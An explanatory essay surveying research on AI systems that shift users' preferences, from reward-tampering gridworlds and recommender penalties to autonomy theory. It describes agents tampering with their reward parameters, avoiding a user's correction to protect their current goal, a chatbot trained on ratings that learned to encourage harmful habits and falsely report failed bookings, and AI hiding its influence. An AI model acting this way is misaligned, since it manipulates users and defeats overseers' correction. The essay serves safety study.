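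The researchers give the intended reward parameter and the implemented one separate circles. The implemented parameter, Θ_t, is the one running on the agent's computer at step t, and it can change. In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the implemented function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

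An agent's behaviour depends on which parameter it uses to evaluate future steps.

| Parameter used for future steps | What the agent may have reason to change | What it does on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The one in place at each future step | The parameter | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| The current one, allowing for later changes of goal | Only threats to the current parameter | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
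| The current one, ignoring later changes of goal | Nothing about the parameter | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| The intended one, inferred from evidence | The evidence, to make it more informative | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
| The one that would have resulted from a safe policy | The evidence about that parameter | Collects diamonds |

The agent in the top row maximises real-time reward. Both agents that use the current parameter prefer rocks at first and differ only in how they plan. One predicts that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, so it protects its present goal. The other plans as though it would always keep that goal, so it sees no advantage in avoiding the correction.

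In Alice's case, a protective assistant that currently serves her interest in health would have reason to keep her from losing that interest. The other kind would let her change and then serve her new tastes, because it defers to whatever she wants at the time, however she came to want it.

The results for agents that use the current parameter depend on assumptions that are more plausible for a computer program than for a person. One assumption is that the parameter doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, but Alice's θ affects what she buys for herself. If the assistant judges future meals by her present concern for health, it gains from strengthening that concern, because she will then buy salad on the evenings when the assistant isn't ordering. The diagram now has a path from the assistant's action through θ to her fridge and on to the reward, so the assistant may have a reason to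 influence her even if it plans with the current parameter.

Inferring the intended parameter, as in an assistance game, assumes that there is one. It also leaves the agent with an incentive to get better evidence, which Everitt and colleagues warn could lead it to forcefully interrogate the user. The agent may also ignore a valid correction if the designer is wrong about how the user's behaviour reflects her intentions.

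An agent that uses a hypothetical parameter avoids some of this difficulty, but its designer has to decide which policy counts as safe. The agent can also ignore things that people actually want. Suppose the assistant's explanation of cholesterol has given Alice a considered interest in healthy food. If the safe policy would have said nothing about cholesterol, the agent ignores her new interest.

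Making the reward function depend on the whole history doesn't remove the incentive to tamper either. Such a function could penalise an agent for replacing it, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the penalty disappears once the agent has installed the replacement.

### Effects that don't pass through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, allow preferences to affect the rest of the world and change what the agent gets credit for. They call a part of the state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Their method has three steps:

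1. Divide the state into a delicate part z, such as a person's preferences, and the rest, s.
2. Choose a default and predict how z would develop under it.
3. Score each action by its effects on s, while keeping z on the predicted course in the calculation.

An assistant that follows this path-specific objective gets credit for a better dinner but not for making Alice easier to please. It also has no reason to stop her preferences from changing.

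The paper illustrates the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route 10, but someone is standing on the short route beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets the reward of 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the reward is calculated as if they stayed on the path, pushing them gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route.

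If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, since an agent should respond to the world as it is. The result can be more troubling when preferences are involved. Suppose the calculation keeps Bob's θ at its current value. While he is natural, exposing him to conspiracy theories scores −100 at every step, so the AI leaves him alone. But if a friend converts him with three steps left, continued exposure scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300. The AI had no incentive to convert him, but it now has an incentive to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, even though he would become natural again if it stopped.

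Using inaction as the default doesn't help here. The AI predicts that without exposure, Bob would be in his natural state from the next step on, so it plans to expose him once more and then stop. But after that exposure he is still influenced, so the AI makes the same plan again.

Setting the default for z to its value when the AI starts would correspond to the initial-reward rule, and setting it to the course z is predicted to take without the AI would correspond to the natural-shifts rule. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are special cases of their method with different defaults. The designer generally can't measure the path-specific effects by experiment over more than one step, and so needs a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect.

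Removing an agent's incentive to influence the delicate part of the state makes the agent safe only if that part is also stable, meaning that influence without the incentive is unlikely to do harm. The researchers tested this in a recommender simulation with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Users who clicked on recommendations became more loyal to the system, and all users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as a fair goal, though someone worried about compulsive use might have treated loyalty as delicate too.

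Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. It did so without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. An accurate system changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics, so an AI can narrow people's interests just by predicting them well.

### Penalties for predicted shifts

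Since an AI can change people without any incentive to do so, a designer may want to measure the changes directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting before deployment how a recommender would change its users. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate the same users with a new recommender. They assume a known relationship between preferences and choices, but the model learns from the records how preferences change.

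To decide which changes are suspicious, the researchers compare them with two "safe shifts". In one, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, they develop the preferences they would have had with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. The penalised recommender maximises an equally weighted sum of three scores for the items users pick, one under their current preferences and one under the preferences in each safe shift.

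The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users tended to drift towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Their choices were more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated users, and the sums differ slightly from the totals of the other columns because of rounding.

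| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement and pushed users into one small region. Judged by their original preferences, the value of what users ended up choosing was slightly negative. The short-sighted recommender had a similar but weaker effect. The penalty kept the long-term recommender's users much closer to both safe comparisons, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that the researchers describe as slight.

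These recommenders trained on the users' true dynamics, which no company would know. When the researchers trained them on the learned model instead, the sums under the true dynamics were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. Under the learned model, the unpenalised recommender's sum was 7.17, more than twice its true value, but still lower than the penalised recommender's.

The researchers trained the penalised recommenders to maximise the sum, so its rise shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that the result is better for users. They also chose a simulation that rewards manipulation, and they note that real systems may not work this way.

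Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method involves normative choices. They would ideally compare users with people who had access to all content and full control over their own development, but they use a random feed as a practical substitute. A random feed also affects preferences, and in the simulation it moved them in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders. The method also penalises harmless or welcome changes that don't resemble either comparison. A harmful change can still increase the summed score, for example by raising the current score by 3 and lowering each of the others by 1.

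### What trained systems have done

Researchers have used language models to test whether such behaviour appears without a hand-built recommender. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users gave high ratings to encouragement of their harmful habits, and the model learned to provide it. The model also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

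When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety data didn't help much in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

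Most of these results concern feedback more than preferences. The simulated drug user already wanted encouragement, and the traveller still wanted a ticket. The closest case to a change in θ involved conversations in which undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. Their main experiments also rewarded only one or two turns of conversation, because training on up to ten was unstable, so they provide little evidence about incentives over long horizons.

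More recent experiments have measured changes in real people, using chatbots that the researchers hadn't trained to cause those changes. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became significantly more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation. They made this choice immediately afterwards, so it may have reflected a recent experience more than a lasting preference. The researchers therefore designed a month-long follow-up with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to daily conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

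*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 200 US adults reasoned about decisions, some of them with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner". People who talked to any of the three systems gave higher priority to values with a personal focus than did a control group whose AI material wasn't interactive. The chatbots' instructions didn't mention values. The shift had faded by the next task, and the participants' values had not detectably converged.

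Users also influence the AI, which complicates such measurements. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked influence in both directions while 266 people considered controversial topics with fixed statements, an ordinary chatbot or a personalised one. If a chatbot adapts to a user's opinions, the two can end up agreeing more even though the user hasn't changed her mind, so growing agreement is poor evidence of a change in θ.

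Over a longer period, some preferences look quite stable. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in November 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. The share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92.0% agreed that their original description still reflected their preferences. This is evidence against the idea that heavier use quickly changes what people want from AI. However, people may readily endorse their own earlier words, and the question covered only preferences about AI, so their other tastes and values may have changed more.

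These studies suggest that θ can depend on when the AI measures it. If Alice's assistant infers her values while she is discussing a decision with it, it may record a priority that she will no longer hold by her next task. It could then set up a year of deliveries based on that priority. None of the studies tests whether a commercial system has an incentive to change its users.

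## Can a fuller description of the state identify the right evaluation?

Most people accept some ways of changing a person's preferences and object to others. A detailed enough model of a situation might show which changes are acceptable, and therefore which of the person's reward functions an AI should follow.

### Diana and Bob

An example by Carroll and colleagues shows why it is hard to identify the right evaluation from a fuller description of the state. Diana is tired and doomscrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Diana doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but when she is energised, she wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

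Tired Diana gives the two actions the same rewards as natural Bob, and energised Diana gives them the same rewards as influenced Bob. The transition probabilities match too, so the two problems differ only in their names. But many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would let it nudge Diana, because they think her energised self better represents what she cares about.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right way for the AI to behave, the mathematical structure of a DR-MDP may not reveal it. The argument has five steps:

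1. If a rule uses only formal structure, it gives matching answers to any two problems that differ only in the names of their states, actions and reward parameters.
2. Bob's problem and Diana's problem differ only in these names.
3. Under such a rule, the AI therefore has to treat Bob and Diana alike.
4. The AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.
5. Every such rule is therefore wrong about at least one of them.

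Initial reward and ParetoUD, for example, leave both people alone, while final reward influences both.

The judgement in step 4 is the easiest part to reject. Carroll and colleagues adopt it only for the sake of argument and worry that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. In their ratings of the example, they tentatively favour leaving her alone and put a question mark next to nudging her. Someone who always gives priority to the person's initial wishes can accept that the two cases are alike.

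That position has trouble with other cases, though. Suppose an infection has made a patient delirious, and she refuses her medicine. Each dose keeps her lucid until the next one is due. When lucid, she wants the doses to continue no matter what she says when delirious. If we assign her case the same numbers, it has the same structure as Bob's, but most people would treat her.

The argument shows only that a rule needs more than the formal structure to reach both verdicts. It leaves open whether there is a right answer and whether an AI could find it. Carroll and colleagues go further, claiming that if a problem starts at random with either Bob or Diana, any trajectory utility U must be wrong about one of them. This holds only if U ignores which person the AI is dealing with. If the state records who it is, U can use natural Bob's rewards in one case and energised Diana's in the other.

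Carroll and colleagues agree that a designer can pick a suitable U by hand for simple examples. They are more concerned about open-ended settings such as social media, where an AI's choices may affect people's hobbies, travel interests and political affiliations, and nobody can write a separate rule for every case.

A tired person's annoyance at a nudge is surely milder than Bob's horror, but milder rewards for Diana can still be rescaled to match Bob's exactly. Suppose tired Diana gives 0 to being left alone and −1 to a nudge, while energised Diana gives them 0 and 2. Multiplying tired Diana's rewards by 110 and adding 10 gives natural Bob's 10 and −100. Multiplying energised Diana's rewards by 100 and subtracting 100 gives influenced Bob's −100 and 100. These changes don't affect how either Diana ranks policies over a fixed number of steps. So if rewards can't be compared between different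 selves and different people, mild annoyance and horror have the same structure here. If they can be compared, a rule could also use the strength of an objection.

### Recording how the change came about

One could reply that anything relevant to resolving the conflict should appear in the person's rewards or elsewhere in the model, and that a model without it is flawed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument partly relies on such an omission.

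Suppose the state also records how the person acquired her current θ. The AI changes Bob by exposing him to false claims. It changes Diana by getting her to exercise, and she can later assess for herself what it did for her. One possible rule is to score the whole course of events by the most recent θ that the person did not acquire through false claims.

For Bob, that is always his natural θ, so the rule works like initial reward. For Diana, it is whatever θ she ends up with, so the rule works like final reward. Under this rule, the best policy is to leave Bob alone and always nudge Diana. The reply therefore succeeds against the original argument, because a rule that depends on the new variable can produce both verdicts.

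The variable is a factual record, and the value judgement is in the rule that denies authority to preferences that came from false claims. Nothing in the state prevents a modeller from using the same variable to deny authority to preferences that came from exercise, in which case the AI would convert Bob and leave Diana on the couch.

The modeller also makes a judgement in choosing which facts to record.

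| Fact about the change | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| The AI relied on false claims | Yes | No |
| The person can later check the effects | Hardly | Yes |
| The person objected beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| The person approves afterwards | Yes | Yes |

A model that records only objections and later approval can't separate the two cases. Even a model that records all four facts leaves some cases hard to judge. Suppose the trainer gets Diana off the couch by falsely telling her that a friend is waiting at the gym. She has then acquired her new θ through both a false claim and exercise that she can assess, and someone has to decide which fact matters more.

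Moral philosophers generally agree that two cases can't deserve different verdicts unless they also differ in some other way. The reply is therefore right that if Bob and Diana deserve different treatment, a complete enough description will include a fact that distinguishes them. But it will also include facts like Diana's hair colour. A rule can use the description to tell the two cases apart, but the description doesn't show which of their differences matter.

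Carroll and colleagues mainly respond that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice, and getting people to express it as rewards would be harder still. That is probably true, but the problem of choosing a rule would remain even if the description were complete.

### The same preferences with different histories

History is still useful to a modeller because it can distinguish people whose current θ is the same. Suppose Carl, through years of his own reading, came to the same views as the influenced Bob. Their current θ is identical, but many people would let the AI show Carl the material he asks for and would want it to stop showing Bob the material that converted him.

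Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as governing oneself rather than being directed by desires that somebody else has simply imposed. Weimer (2014) reports in *Autonomy and History* that many theorists consider a desire autonomous only if it has the right history, which usually means the right origins.

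The main argument for this view uses "psychological twins", which Weimer (2009) describes in *Beyond History* as two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while a neurologist or a team of brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. If only the first person has her desires autonomously, the difference must lie in their histories, because the two are now psychologically identical.

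Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes three conditions that John Christman had proposed for an autonomous desire:

- The person didn't resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her self-reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

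The influenced Bob's desire for conspiracy theories fails the first condition, assuming that the natural Bob would have resisted it. Diana's case is less clear because she resists the nudge but may not resist coming to enjoy exercise.

In later work that Weimer describes, Mele calls a person "compelled" to have a value if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and as a result she is practically unable to shed it. Those capacities include critically assessing her own values. Bob becomes the unclear case on this test. If he read the material and found it convincing, he used his critical capacities, though badly, and his new views wear off once the exposure stops. Christman's and Mele's conditions therefore sort the cases differently, so a designer who wants to record "autonomous" as a variable has to choose a theory first.

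A desire's good origin may not be enough either. Mele imagines an addiction specialist who carefully decides to make herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later judges the experiment too dangerous but can no longer get rid of the desire. She developed it autonomously, but she no longer governs herself with respect to it. An assistant following the rule from the previous example, which checks only for false claims, might keep supplying her with heroin. Mele suggests also requiring that she can now shed the desire or does not rationally judge it best to shed it. Weimer agrees that autonomy depends on present control as well as on history.

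### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann applies a similar idea to AI. Her workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that people's values are malleable, that only some value changes are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect how values change. She wants AI systems to neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

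The second requirement counts against rules that only protect the original θ. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy thought patterns when a therapy chatbot learns his reward function. A chatbot that keeps maximising this function will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his reward function later may not help, because the chatbot may already have kept him from changing his mind.

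Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change by how it happens, not by what the person ends up valuing. She suggests looking at how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed or stopped it. Bob's conversion does badly on this test. Diana's case depends on facts the example leaves out. If she signed up for a personal trainer last week and asked it to be persistent, she directed part of the process herself. If the trainer came with her phone and she can't turn it off, the nudges look much worse. The phrase "personal trainer" probably makes people assume she signed up, which may explain some of their sympathy for the nudges.

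### Do origins matter, and can an AI know them?

Some philosophers deny that a preference's origins matter. Weimer reports that Harry Frankfurt appears to see no relevant difference between the psychological twins, at least when discussing free action. The view has some appeal because nobody chooses her genes or upbringing, so if every outside cause disqualified a preference, hardly any would be left. Perhaps an AI should consider only whether the person now endorses what she wants.

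An implanted value can become the standard by which a person endorses things. Weimer points out that brainwashers could leave their victim's capacity for self-reflection intact and make the new values central to her identity. If the AI asks Bob, once he has been influenced, whether he is glad that he changed, he will answer according to the values he now holds as a conspiracy theorist.

Christman (1993) replied to Mele's criticisms in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, but he later replaced his theory with a hypothetical test. The test is whether the person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on it at length in light of how she had acquired it. Weimer doubts that this can separate the twins, since the result depends on the person's present psychology, which is the same in both.

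The origins of preferences also matter for a reason that doesn't depend on any theory of autonomy. If an AI defers completely to what people currently want, it can gain by making them want things that are easy to provide. If it ignores preferences that it produced by deception, it gains nothing by producing them. Someone who sides with Frankfurt about the twins could still accept this as a rule for AI systems, much as a court may exclude a forced confession without deciding whether it is true.

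Such a rule has a drawback once the AI has influenced Bob. Influenced Bob really does give −100 to being left alone. If the AI ignores this because of where his preferences came from, it holds him to views he no longer has. His history may be a good reason not to reward the AI for converting him, but it is a weaker reason to ignore his present distress.

Another objection is that an AI can't observe origins. The twins would answer every question about their present preferences in the same way, so the AI would need records of the past, and records rarely establish causes. Suppose a perfect experiment shows that 50% of people like Bob become conspiracy theorists with the AI's feed and 30% do so without it, and that the feed never prevents anyone from becoming one. Among those who saw the feed and changed, the share who changed because of it is

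(0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.4.

The AI still can't tell whether Bob belongs to this 40%. Its model treats the origin of his θ as another hidden part of the state and assigns a probability to each possible origin. An AI that can get more reward by making the origin of θ look good also has a reason to hide its influence, for instance by getting Bob's friends to send him the articles.

The origin of a change in θ is still relevant. A company can log what its AI told people and check whether the claims were true, even if it can't trace every change of mind. A designer could also restrict the AI's methods directly, by forbidding false claims whatever their effect on θ.

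### Preferences about changing preferences

Instead of relying on a theory of autonomy, a modeller could ask people which changes they would accept. A preference about one's own preferences is a meta-preference. To include meta-preferences in a DR-MDP, a modeller could let the reward function also score the change from one θ to the next:

R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_t, θ_{t+1}).

This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by their own standards. Tired Diana may hate being nudged but still wish she wanted to work out, while natural Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist.

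The AI still needs a rule for using these scores. Under real-time reward, for example, the rewards after conversion would still outweigh natural Bob's objection to being converted if the horizon were long enough. A designer might instead require the person's approval before any change. That would protect Bob but create other problems.

One problem is that people can approve of changes that turn out badly for them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life he had chosen. Derek's earlier self wants the AI to do this, but Carroll and colleagues consider the outcome undesirable.

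A person may also approve a series of small changes that add up to one she would have refused if proposed all at once. Suppose Alice always accepts a shift of 0.1 in the weight she puts on health, but nothing larger. Eight such shifts can take the weight from 0.9 to 0.1.

Meta-preferences can change too, so the two Bobs may disagree about whether anyone should have converted him. The modeller could ask each of them how people's views about conversion should be allowed to change, but influenced Bob may answer that differently too. Adding another level of preferences doesn't help by itself, because each level is also part of θ, and the AI may be able to influence all of θ.

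The regress can stop if the different selves agree at some level. Suppose both Bobs think nobody should change people's minds with falsehoods, and influenced Bob approves of his conversion only because he believes the conspiracy theories are true. The two Bobs then disagree about a fact, and evidence about the theories can show which of them is applying their shared standard correctly. In this case, a fuller description does identify the right evaluation. But if influenced Bob thinks lying to people is fine as long as they end up in the movement, there is no shared standard, and the designer has to choose one.

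### Constructive Alignment

*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, combines many of these ideas in one model. It starts from the claims that preferences come in layers, change over time and form partly through interaction. The four layers are short-term wants, practical goals, identity (long-term commitments about what sort of person to be) and abstract values. When Diana is tired, she might want to stay on the couch while still aiming to run five kilometres and thinking of herself as an active person.

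The model's state contains the world state x_t, the layered preferences θ_t and the person's beliefs b_t. The AI chooses an action a_t. Designers and institutions control the interaction structure m_t, which covers how the AI presents information and asks for input. All of these affect what comes next:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).

Separating a_t from m_t helps show whether a change in someone's preferences came from the AI's choices or the product's design. The AI can't observe θ_t or b_t, so it has to infer them.

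Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a control problem, in which the AI steers a changing system while keeping it within limits. The AI tries to maximise an estimate of R*(τ), the person's true well-being over a whole course of events τ, but it may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. They call these constraints meta-preferences. In their usage, the term means limits on how an AI may change a person, which needn't be limits that she has asked for. They propose five:

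- **Inner coherence.** D_coh measures how much the layers of preference conflict at each step. The total over time, Σ γᵗ D_coh, must stay below a tolerance.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person's dissatisfaction with the course of events, judged by her final preferences θ_T, must stay below a tolerance.
- **Bounded influence.** At each step, the AI compares the person's expected preferences with those she would have under a baseline policy. There is a limit on the difference at any one step and another on the total.
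- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should preserve her future options. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this one.

The constraint of reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, since influenced Bob fully approves of constant exposure. Inner coherence may not protect him either, because a committed conspiracy theorist can have goals, an identity and values that fit together well. Inner coherence would favour a Diana whose habits match her ambitions, but an AI could make her equally coherent by persuading her to stop caring about fitness.

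Bounded influence treats Bob and Diana alike if they have the same baseline. If the original self is 0 and the changed self is 1, ten steps of constant influence produce a difference of 1 after each step and a total of 10 in both cases, so any pair of limits permits both changes or forbids both. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline may depend on the context, and that an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor. If the baseline for Diana is a human trainer who would have nudged her just as often, the difference is 0, so the verdict depends on the choice of baseline.

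The formula can also miss influence because it compares average preferences. Suppose Alice's weight on health would be 0.5 under the baseline, and the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to push it to 0 or 1. Her expected weight is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero. Measuring the distance between the full probability distributions would avoid this problem.

Of the constraints, epistemic integrity separates the two cases most clearly, because conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate and an honest nudge doesn't affect Diana's. It can do this because the state includes beliefs and the designer has supplied a standard for judging them. But it only forbids making errors worse, so if a friend has already convinced Bob of the theories, the AI could keep showing them to him as long as his beliefs didn't become less accurate. Kanwal and Tran also limit the constraint to factual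 errors, so it doesn't help when someone's preferences change without a factual mistake.

They present the five constraints as consistent with their claims about preferences and supported by empirical research, but they don't derive them. They describe the constraints as "not uniquely correct" and as normative choices. No derivation is available, because the fact that preferences change doesn't imply that we should judge what came before by a person's final preferences, and the fact that interaction shapes preferences doesn't imply that an AI should shape them as little as possible. The tolerances, the measures of conflict, the baseline, and the balance between flourishing and satisfied preferences in R* are also open choices.

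Kanwal and Tran want designers to make these choices openly instead of hiding them in a reward function. This is an advantage because people can only argue about a baseline or a tolerance if they know what it is. They also acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because intervening may then be necessary to preserve her agency. But a designer can only apply that exception after deciding which of her preferences are the problem.
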